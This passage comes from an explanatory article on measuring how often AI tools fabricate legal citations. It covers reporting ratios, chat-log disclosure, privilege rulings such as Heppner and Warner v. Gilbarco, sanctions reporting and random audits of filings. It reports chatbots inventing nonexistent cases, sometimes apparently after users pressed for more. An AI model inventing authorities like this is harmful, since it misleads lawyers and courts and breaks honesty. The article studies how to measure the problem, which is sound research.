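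The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a rash has many possible causes, while a plausible but nonexistent court case has few apart from AI. But a report about a drug normally names the drug, and court records may not name the AI tool.

Drug-safety analysts have a partial way around the missing number of users. They compare the mix of side effects reported for one drug with the mix for others:

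*reporting ratio* = *share of the drug's reports that mention the effect* / *share of other drugs' reports that mention it*.

Researchers could do the same with citation errors. Suppose nonexistent cases appear in 75% of the entries that name a general chatbot but only 30% of those that name a legal research product, a ratio of 2.5. This would suggest that when the research products fail, they more often misrepresent real decisions, as one would expect of retrieval tools. "Commit or Abstain?" counts 933 matters, out of 2,203 in the tracker, in which someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support, so there should be enough errors of both kinds to compare. The estimate would be rough because so few entries name a tool, and it could mislead if courts checked quotations more closely once a lawyer had admitted using ChatGPT.

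### Records that would reveal more

Several kinds of record could fill the gaps, and some already exist in part.

| Record | Does it exist? | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Orders giving the tool, version and prompts | Partly, in a few cases such as *Mata* | Which systems fail, and on what kind of request? |
| Preserved chat logs | Sometimes, but courts rarely see them | Did the model invent a case after an empty search, or after the user pressed it? |
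| Mandatory reports of sanctions | For some bankruptcy sanctions | How do penalties differ between courts and over time? |
| Random audits of filings | Apparently not | How common are fabricated citations? |
| Developers' analyses of legal conversations | Developers publish broader studies of chatbot use | How often does a model abstain when it has no case to cite? |

A judge could obtain the tool, version and prompts by asking for them in a show-cause order. The appeals court in *Lnu* has moved towards this by instructing lawyers who learn of an error to "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source", as quoted by Vaquill.

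With a full log, researchers could run a controlled experiment on a real request. If the developer still offered the same model, they could rerun the conversation and change one prompt at a time. For example, they could replace "show me more cases" with a neutral question and see whether the model stopped inventing cases.

People don't always keep such logs. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution lawsuit in Connecticut, an expert's research assistant used GPT-4o in 2025 to help choose which documents the expert would review. The dispute isn't about fabricated citations, but it could affect how experts document their use of AI. In November 2026 Judge Oliver upheld an order to disclose the prompts because they were part of the basis for the expert's opinions. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), nobody had kept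 a complete record of them. If courts applied the same reasoning to declarations like Hancock's in *Kohls*, they could read what an expert typed instead of relying on his memory, as long as he had saved it.

Lawyers and litigants can have stronger grounds than expert witnesses for withholding a log. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Two federal courts applied these rules to chatbots in February 2026, with opposite results:

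- In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff held that neither rule protected documents that a defendant had generated with a consumer version of Claude. Proskauer explains that this was partly because the company running the tool could potentially see them.
- In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan magistrate judge protected a pro se plaintiff's use of AI tools. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* gives the reasoning: chatbots are "tools, not persons", so typing something into one does not disclose it to an adversary.

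The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association reports that another court followed *Warner* in *Morgan v. V2X*, which also involved a pro se litigant. If this view prevails, opponents will find it especially hard to get logs from pro se litigants, who account for most recorded cases. Litigants could still hand over their logs voluntarily, as the lawyers in *Mata* did.

Privilege is less of an obstacle to reporting sanctions, because judges generally impose them in public orders. The federal courts' administrative office already has to publish yearly statistics on certain sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases, a requirement that Oliver Roberts cites as a precedent for his reporting proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026). But such statistics would not include prompts, and federal reporting would leave out state courts.

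A random audit would be more work, but not an impossible amount. To estimate a share *p* of filings to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, researchers need a sample of about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

If about 2% of filings contain a fabrication, estimating that share to within one percentage point requires checking about 750 filings. At 11 citations per filing, the average in the drafts that Liu and colleagues generated, those filings would contain about 8,300 citations. Software could check them first, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. If the software flagged 3% of the citations, as in the earlier screening example, people would need to check about 250 by hand.

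Those searches would often require Westlaw or Lexis. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query, so 250 searches could cost as much as $25,000. The audit would be cheaper in Canada, where the free database CanLII covers all the country's courts and is generally complete for decisions since 2001.

An audit could also show whether fabrications come from a few reckless filers or many ordinary ones. In academic papers, Yin found that invented references were spread thinly across many papers whose other references were mostly real. Court records can't show whether this is true of legal filings, because a brief with 14 invented cases is much more likely to attract attention than a brief with one.

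Developers have the conversations that courts never see, including those in which a chatbot declined to cite a case. They could select conversations in which users asked for case law, look up every citation, and count how often each model version gave a real case, invented one or said it had none. That would measure how likely each version is to invent a case in real use.

Privacy makes such an analysis difficult but probably not impossible. In a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to produce millions of ChatGPT logs. Susskind (2026) explains in *Discoverability of AI Data* that the court judged that anonymising the logs and restricting their use was enough to reduce the privacy concerns. Legal conversations are harder to anonymise than most, because the facts of a dispute can identify the people in it even without their names.

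Reviewing logs for privileged material is also expensive. In the same litigation, the court estimated that a privilege review of more than 80,000 entries in the New York Times's records of its own AI use would take over 1,300 hours and cost over $1 million. The court refused to make the Times produce the records, though mainly because they were not relevant.

A developer could analyse conversations itself and publish only the totals, rather than hand the conversations over. Outsiders would have to trust a company that benefits from a low error rate, unless an independent auditor could check a sample in confidence. The totals would also include invented cases that users later caught, so they would measure how the model behaves rather than how many fabrications reach a court.
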